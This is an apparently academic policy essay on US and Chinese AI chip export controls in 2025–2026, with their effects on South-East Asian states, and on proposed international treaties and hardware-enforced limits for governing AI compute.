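By December Johari was relying on the agreement he had called void. The United States had imposed a 10 per cent tariff over forced labour and was proposing another 18 per cent over excess industrial capacity, for a total of 28 per cent. Johari told parliament that the agreement capped tariffs at 19 per cent and that the United States should take Malaysia's commitments into account, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026).

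Malaysia's record closely fits the simple condition for compliance. It signed when refusing seemed likely to bring a heavy penalty, backed away when that penalty disappeared, and returned to the text when a new one seemed likely. An Indian research group quoted in Business Today's *Tariff ruling triggers first exit* (2026) had predicted that other signatories might leave too, since they faced new American investigations with or without a deal.

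Malaysia tightened its chip controls, but it seems to have done so more because of threats than because of the treaty. In early July 2025 the press reported a draft American rule to restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Within two weeks, and three months before signing the treaty, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. In November 2026 Johari said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). How strictly officials enforce these rules is unknown.

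### The licences of November 2026

The American rule arrived on 16 November 2026, in a broader form. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its two main parts. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for diversion. They also need one to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese-owned companies access to computing power above a limit equal to about 750 H100s. A data centre already providing that much has 90 days to get a licence.

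Officials will judge applications from the five countries case by case, weighing how well each country's own export controls work and how much it cooperates with American enforcement. The bureau can therefore reward a helpful government without changing the rule. It can also punish an unhelpful one, and Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* noted that the Commerce Department may consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. The bureau invited comments when the rule was already taking effect, as with the chip-equipment rules of 2024.

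The case for such conditions rests partly on smuggling. An industry adviser said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that most reported diversions of chips or computing power to Chinese companies over the past two years have run through South-East Asia. Singapore prosecutors have charged three men with lying about where AI servers would end up. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of diverting Nvidia chips, though the company says its business is lawful.

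The larger gap was legal, because Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad that they could not import. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If that is roughly right, controls on shipments alone would miss a large share of China's AI computing power.

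Buyers complain first that the rules burden some companies more than others. An American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence if it files monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply and wait. CNA's adviser expected delays of months for companies with Chinese links, and lenders hold back money when delivery dates are uncertain. In January 2026 the bureau had also dropped its presumption of denial for some chips sold to China itself, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The two rules do not cover all the same chips, but a Malaysian firm might fairly ask why it now needs a licence because of a risk that the chips reach China. The grievance resembles the European one over Nvidia and ASML.

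Complying with American rules also risks Chinese retaliation. In May 2025, China's commerce ministry warned that companies carrying out American restrictions on Huawei's chips could be breaking Chinese law, according to Okun and Viterale in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*.

Public reactions were nevertheless mild. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reported that Johari told data centres to comply. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but would help American officials carry out checks there. He also said most chips recorded as sold to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore and the United States began talks on keeping access open for trusted users. These states had far less to bargain with than the Dutch. They seem to be complying because it serves their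 interests, and three weeks is too short to know whether this will last.

### China's rules for foreign products

China has used the same method as the American foreign direct product rule. On 9 October 2025 it announced that companies anywhere in the world would need its permission to export products containing more than 0.1 per cent of certain Chinese rare-earth materials, or made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, and China refines most of the world's supply. The rule also barred licences for military users, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025).

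The United States could retaliate, and President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). In the truce that eased the Nexperia dispute, China suspended the October rules for a year and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its ownership rule. Other importers benefited from the truce without taking part in the negotiations. The rule on foreign products never took full effect, so there is no evidence of whether those importers would have obeyed it.

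On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its new rare earth controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It later extended a separate pause, on its ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, to 27 January. Ordinary licensing still applies to these minerals, as does a ban on sales to the American military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China also still requires licences for the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025. Short extensions let Beijing maintain the threat of restrictions while giving up little, but they also give every buyer a reason to look for another source.

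China is now extending the approach to AI. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Exporters must register in advance until the list is final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Foreign users have little to resist yet, but the draft means that a state that adopts Chinese AI to escape American conditions may face Chinese ones later.

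### What buyers can do

Some states try to profit from their position between the two powers. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states" and describes three strategies: delaying a choice, aligning on some issues only, and helping rival systems agree on standards. The third depends on neither power being able to check the other's AI systems, in which case both might value a trusted third party to test or certify them. This is plausible, but Singapore's experience in November suggests that a reputation for reliability doesn't protect a broker once one power sees it as a leak. Gregory Poling of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told Okun and Viterale that the American message was to have no Chinese customers. The rule itself is less strict, since it allows licences and sets a threshold, but cautious firms may still avoid all Chinese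 customers.

To hedge between suppliers, a government also needs a second supplier that it dares to use. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, but the government distanced itself from the project almost immediately.

Owning computers gives a government more protection, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give it a different kind of protection. The table compares three arrangements for a government that now depends on American services.

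| Arrangement | If the model is withdrawn | If cloud access ends | If chip sales stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model on an American cloud | Service stops | Service stops | Little immediate effect |
| Open-weight model on an American cloud | Service continues | Service stops until other machines are found | Little immediate effect |
| Open-weight model in a domestic data centre | Service continues | Service continues | Service continues until the chips age |

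States that rely on foreign technology risk losing access to it at short notice. In *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026), García-Herrero and Dutta recount that on 13 June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave the AI company Anthropic ninety minutes to limit two of its best models to American citizens. Anthropic could not do so in time, so it withdrew them worldwide. García-Herrero and Dutta propose that states outside the United States and China pool enough computing power to keep essential services going. These states would still depend on foreign technology, but they could withstand a cut-off for a while and use that time to negotiate renewed access.

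Their argument is sound for models and cloud services but weaker for chips. European public supercomputers, which they cite as a precedent, rely heavily on American processors. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre may need new American permission even for chips it already owns if it starts renting them to Chinese companies on a large scale.

Open-weight models are the cheapest way for buyers to avoid these conditions. Rohozinski (2026), in *Sovereignty by Download*, notes that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, briefly led the open-weight rankings in April 2026, and argues that each tightening of American controls strengthens the case for such models. Nobody can take back a copy that a government has downloaded. But the next version may need a Chinese licence, and American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models. Business Standard reported a former OpenAI researcher's finding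 that several leading Chinese developers had built their latest models on Nvidia chips, so this option still depends partly on American hardware.

Most of what governments call AI sovereignty is still at the planning stage. Rohozinski cites €109 billion in French investment pledges, national programmes in India and Saudi Arabia, and Apertus, an open model that Switzerland released in 2025. Apertus is finished, but it was trained on a supercomputer that uses Nvidia chips. He also cites an estimate that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power and China 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. A rise in that remaining share would not show greater independence, because the estimate is based on where the machines are located, not on who made the chips or can cut off the supply. For example, a Gulf campus full of American processors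 would raise the share but make its host more dependent on American suppliers.

Rare earths provide a better measure, because trade data show where a country's supplies come from. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China held back shipments to Japan, which at the time bought about 90 per cent of its rare earths from China. Japan financed the Australian mining company Lynas, built up stocks and found ways to use less. The share it bought from China fell to around 60 per cent over the following decade. This is the kind of diversification that Clayton and colleagues' model predicts, with public money going to a single alternative source. But it was slow, and Japan remained almost entirely dependent on China for some of the heavier rare earths, several of which China restricted in April 2025.

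## Proposed international agreements on computing power and AI

The chip rules now in dispute are national, and other states can accept, work around or refuse them. Since 2024, researchers have drafted international arrangements for AI that would extend or replace such rules. No government has adopted any of them. Each draft has to specify who decides, who inspects and what happens to a state that refuses.

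### Why the drafts start with chips

Governments can count chips, unlike ideas for better software. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Clusters of fewer than 100 would be much harder to find.

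The chips also come from very few makers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Only about 1 in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip, so rules on these chips could leave phones and cars unaffected. The most advanced AI chips also go out of date quickly, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

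Compute is only a rough measure of danger. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) still prefer it to tests of what a model can do, because a test finds only the dangers its designers thought of, and a limit on compute applies before the model exists. The main weakness of compute limits is that training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be matched in four years with about 1.2 × 10²². An agreement would have to keep lowering its limits, so the power to revise them matters at least as much as the original text.

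### Five designs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require inspectors to approve those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict some AI research.

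Belfield wants AI development to continue under supervision. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check compliance. Under a linked Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that met those standards.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "compute pause button", which combines chips that block computation beyond a set amount, a global chip registry, export controls and production quotas.

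*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could prove to outsiders how much computation a training run used without revealing the model, and it could block forbidden computations.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) call for a loose American-led network of democracies without a formal organisation. The network would aim to keep most AI data centres in democracies and would set no limit on AI training.

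| Proposal | Who writes and changes the rules | Who inspects | States that stay out | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence treaty (Scher and colleagues) | A council, at first the United States and China, by consensus | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | No AI chips or chip-making equipment; sanctions and, in the last resort, attack | 12 months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters |
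| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The agency sets standards; chip-producing states control sales | The agency | No large purchases of advanced chips | By giving up certification, and with it new chips |
| Pause button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Governments set limits; an expert panel revises thresholds | Auditors of supply chains and computing records | Export controls | A matter for the treaty that adopts it |
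| Hardware guarantees (Petrie and colleagues) | Several states sign each change | The chip itself, backed by physical checks | Access only to chips made outside the system | By obtaining chips without the device |
| Compute coalition (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | The United States and its partners, in changing groups | Outside testers, under common standards | Less favourable access to chips | No treaty to leave |

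### Who would write and revise the rules

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an ordinary member would have little more than a right to be consulted. It could recommend amendments, which the Executive Council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council could amend the treaty for everyone without a vote of the members. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

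The proposal treats a two-member Council as a starting point. Its notes leave membership open to negotiation and acknowledge that countries with large economies or armed forces will join only if the treaty serves their interests.

The Netherlands would have a strong reason to demand a seat on the Council. The draft requires Council consensus for every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even between members, so ASML would need approval from both the United States and China to send such a machine to Taiwan. The treaty would give these two foreign governments a veto over ASML's main business, whereas the MATCH Act would put American controls on some of its sales.

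Taiwan's position would be weaker still. Scher and colleagues suggest that it follow the treaty through a side arrangement, as it does with nuclear inspections. Taiwan, the main producer of advanced AI chips, would then accept inspectors and sales controls without even the formal rights of an ordinary member.

In one way, the draft treats countries more equally than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, because its training ban also covers the United States and China. But existing models would stay in use, with a limit on further training, so the countries that already had the best models would keep an advantage.

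Belfield expects the agency's standards to grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes. By 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of these institutes, and a state outside it would have to meet standards that others had written. The chip agreement needs the active support of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield assumed that alliance ties and shared concern about China would keep them cooperating, which seems less certain after the dispute over the MATCH Act. Still, a joint agreement might suit the Dutch better than American demands if it gave them an equal say in which states qualified.

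The pause button would give experts much of the routine power. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to change thresholds quickly, and cite the European Commission's power to update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full parliamentary vote. This procedure suits a technical adjustment, but a production quota would also divide losses between countries. Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers would lose sales, and importers would compete for fewer chips. Many governments could care more about their share of the quota than about the training limit, and an expert panel has no obvious authority to set those shares.

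A country's influence in the compute coalition would depend on what it contributes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value, so a government that can offer a site with power a year early has something very valuable to a developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also mention the Biden administration's tiered chip rule as one model for favouring members, and suggest that a more durable version might be "negotiated with allies rather than imposed unilaterally".

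Countries that host data centres have less leverage than members of the OPEC oil cartel. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the two because taking even a few per cent of the world's computing power offline would hurt, but they also note that a foreign company often owns the machines and that the host still relies on foreign suppliers for chips. Chips also lose value while idle, whereas oil left in the ground can be sold later. A host that took its data centres offline might never receive another shipment of chips.

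### Who would inspect

Under the superintelligence draft, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give written approval for each training run above the lower limit, in any member country. A member that suspected hidden chips elsewhere could request a challenge inspection, and the inspected country would have to grant access to the suspected site within 24 hours.

A challenge inspection would need the consensus of the Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Copying that rule would protect smaller members better, although the Council would have only two members, and they could still stop an inspection if both voted to.

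The draft relies partly on spying to fill this gap. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned. Other members would have no such guarantee. A small country accused on the basis of American intelligence might be unable to check the evidence, and it would have to answer to a council that included its accuser.

Belfield's agency would start more gently, by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. It would then try remote monitoring that did not reveal what a chip was computing, and only later audit data centres in person. This sequence would give importers time to learn to trust the inspectors, but it may be too slow. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model rules for inspections thirteen years after its founding.

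### Staying out and leaving

Under the superintelligence treaty, members would refuse AI chips and the equipment for making them to any state that did not join. If there were credible evidence that a non-member was trying to build superintelligence, a member could also sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but the target would have no part in the review unless it sat on the Council.

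A state could therefore face force under a treaty it had never signed. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If they are right about the danger, a state's refusal to join does not by itself make force against it unjustified. But a government that doubts the danger would see a treaty that allows two rival powers and their partners to bomb its data centres, and it might hide them.

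A departing member would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during its year of notice. This is meant to stop a country from building up its industry as a member and then leaving to race ahead, but it would also remove most of the bargaining power that Hirschman associated with the option to leave. An importer that left would lose the chips it had already bought, and Taiwan or the Netherlands could lose much of the industry that made it important to the treaty.

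The Secure Chips Agreement has a milder penalty, because a state outside it could regain access to chips by meeting the standards. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would divide states into haves and have-nots, and expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent this. A ban on sales would also encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less compute. Belfield replies that American export controls already create these incentives. That is true for China and a few other countries, but a worldwide agreement would extend them to many states that can now buy chips freely.

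### A chip importer under three arrangements

A hypothetical case shows how a say in the rules can change an importing state's choice. Suppose imported chips are worth 10 a year to the state, and obeying the attached rules costs 3. The state sees an even chance that the rule-writers will soon tighten the rules and raise that cost by 2, which adds an expected cost of 1 a year. Complying is then worth 6 a year, less than the 6.5 it could gain by leaving the regime and buying worse chips from another supplier. If a say in the rules let the state block the increase, complying would be worth 7 a year.

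| Arrangement | Cost of the rules now | Average cost after possible tightening | Yearly gain from staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed rules, with a cut-off for refusal | 3 | 4 | 6 | Go outside |
| Consultative council that drops a useless requirement costing 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Stay |
| Consultative council that changes nothing | 3 | 4 | 6 | Go outside |
| Shared veto over tighter rules | 3 | 3 | 7 | Stay |

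Consultation helps a state only if it changes the text, but a veto helps even if the state never uses it. The table omits the risk that, if many importers hold a veto, the rules will stay loose while AI grows more dangerous. The state would face that danger whether it stayed in the regime or left, so the danger gives it little reason to turn down a veto. Each importer could therefore want a veto even if they would all be safer with no vetoes.

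The result also depends on how much the rival supplier is worth to the state. If that value were only 5, the state would stay in all four cases. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output of AI chips in 2025 at between 1 and 4 per cent of American output, so many importers have no large second source. For now, the threat of a cut-off could keep most of them from leaving, even without giving them any say. A treaty meant to last for decades would still have to work after that shortage ends.

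### A small group or a wide vote

Supporters of a small deciding group argue that it can act faster. A training run may take only months, so several generations of models could appear if members need two years to revise a limit. They also argue that finding secret data centres requires intelligence that no government would share with a hundred others, and that any member able to veto a tighter limit can demand concessions in return for its consent.

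Two members might not act quickly, however, if each suspected the other of seeking an advantage. The fastest procedure in the superintelligence draft is the technical body's 30-day emergency power, which a council of fifteen could grant as easily. The need for secrecy justifies restricting who sees the intelligence, but not who votes on the rules. The holdout problem is harder to answer. Majority voting would solve it, but in Dannenberg's laboratory experiments on treaties, coalitions that voted by majority had fewer members than those that required unanimity. Lower membership matters because one chip-producing country outside an AI agreement could undo much of what its members achieved.

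Giving more countries a vote on the rules could bring in better information about evasion. Smuggled chips tend to pass through countries that did not write the rules, where local customs officers, banks and power companies may notice them first. A government with a vote also has less reason to buy chips from outside the regime.

The states that write the rules could offer easier chip licences, rather than a vote, in exchange for information. A hostile member could also use its seat to learn how inspectors search. And a vote would not win over every state. A country that sees advanced AI as essential to its survival might stay out anyway, as India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

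These arguments apply to different decisions, so one body need not make them all. A few governments could handle intelligence and order emergency limits, and those limits could expire after some months unless a wider membership confirmed them. Importing countries would gain most from a vote on the terms of chip sales and on which uses remain permitted. Their losses are largest in these decisions, and delay is less dangerous.

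### When the chip enforces the rule

If chips could enforce a rule, compliance would depend less on officials being willing to enforce it. A customs officer can let a shipment through, but a chip with Petrie and colleagues' device would block a forbidden computation no matter who owned the chip. States' consent would then matter less in daily operation and more beforehand, when they decide whether to accept the device and who may change its instructions.

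*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a chip's rules could be changed. The chip would accept new rules only with the digital signatures of every state whose approval is required. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a valid update would stop working, so owners could not keep using older, looser rules.

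Requiring unanimous approval protects each approver against abuse, but it lets the government least worried about AI set the limit. A voting system avoids this problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes updates that need approval from *k* of *n* parties, so that no single party can impose excessive restrictions. A state can then block a change alone only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes. If a change needs 7 of 10 votes, for example, a state needs 4 votes to block it. Large powers would probably insist on a blocking share, and smaller states might have to share a single signature. Those smaller states would then have a veto as a bloc, but each would have only a vote on how the bloc uses it.

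Because the rules expire, a state could shut down data centres across the world by refusing to sign a renewal, whereas a veto in the World Trade Organization leaves the existing rules in place. A government that had secretly disabled the device in its own chips could use its veto to switch off everyone else's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests letting a majority of approvers extend the current rules when they cannot agree on new ones. But with only three approvers, two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

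The device might make a powerful state's promises more believable. Schweller doubted that any institution could bind a hegemon, but the chip would reject an unsigned rule no matter which government issued it. The approvers could also build in a minimum that no later update could remove, such as the right to run small computations and models already judged safe. An importing country would then know that its hospitals could keep using such models even after a political dispute. Building in this minimum would be technically hard in early versions.

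The hardware would still bind states unequally. A country that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by making some without the device, but an importer could leave only if someone sold it such chips. The people who design and build the device would also have power over everyone else. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design and letting foreign experts take sample chips apart. That would help, but few importing countries have experts who can do this, so most would have to trust another government's findings.

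How such devices are adopted could add to the distrust. Petrie and colleagues imagine the United States first requiring them in data centres abroad as a condition of chip exports, and major powers later turning them into an international system. Importers would initially know the devices as an American control, and might remain suspicious even under joint ownership.

Automatic enforcement would also remove the delays, loose readings and exceptions that made many past controls tolerable. If a chip applied a rule fully from the first day, a government would have good reason to fight harder over the wording. The political scientist James Fearon similarly argued in 1998 that the longer a treaty will bind its members, the harder they bargain over its terms.

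States could use the device only to verify what a chip had done. The chip's owner could refuse to provide proof, and other states would then decide how to respond. This arrangement leaves more room for consent. It may also be more stable between large powers, because each could abandon the limits as soon as it caught the other cheating.

Two rivals might keep such an agreement if an AI race carried a high enough risk of catastrophe. Suppose the present balance of power is worth 1 to each of them, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the first to cheat has a 75 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth an average of 1.125 when there is no risk of catastrophe. If that risk is more than one in nine, cheating is worth less than 1 and both should keep the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*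 reaches a similar figure of about 10 per cent with its own model. But both calculations cover only two rivals, so neither shows whether an importer with no chance of winning would comply.

Monitoring through chips cannot reveal everything an agreement would need to control, such as whether someone searching for a software flaw means to repair or exploit it, or whether a researcher's notebook contains a better training method. Scher and colleagues therefore add interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and a domestic agency in each country to police forbidden research. All of these depend on local officials, who could do this work badly without anyone abroad noticing. A government's acceptance of the rules would therefore still matter for these tasks, even if every chip worked perfectly.

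### The US–China talks and the offers to other states

By December 2026, the United States and China had begun to talk about AI but were not close to a treaty of this kind. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" without describing any, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

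The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Without a written text, other governments have no terms to check or amend.

The United States and China made separate offers to other states. The United States mainly offered licensed access to chips, with places in Pax Silica's working groups but no vote on export controls. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and has presented itself as a defender of every country's right to develop AI. A seat in that organisation might give a state some say over standards, but it would give no say over American chips or, as far as China has indicated, Chinese export controls.

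Middle powers could also run a joint AI project without the United States. Belfield describes one that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip production, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield sees it mainly as a way for allies to win a better place in an American-led project, where they would probably get only consultation and the right to withdraw, because Washington would not risk being outvoted. Belfield admits that the threat to build a separate project is weakened because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence.

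Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention a French–Emirati data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion and the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's support for cooperation among middle powers. They argue that coalitions without the United States would either lack the scale to compete with China or depend on unequal partnerships with authoritarian states. As Americans making the case for American leadership, they may underrate what such groups could achieve by bargaining together, since a group that could not build the best AI might still withhold something that the United States and China needed.

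An agreement between the two powers to track new chips could not work reliably without inspectors in Taiwanese and South Korean factories and records of the machines ASML ships. South Korea and the Netherlands could ask for a say in the rules in return for their cooperation. They would do better to ask before the two powers agree on a text, because each later change will need the consent of both.
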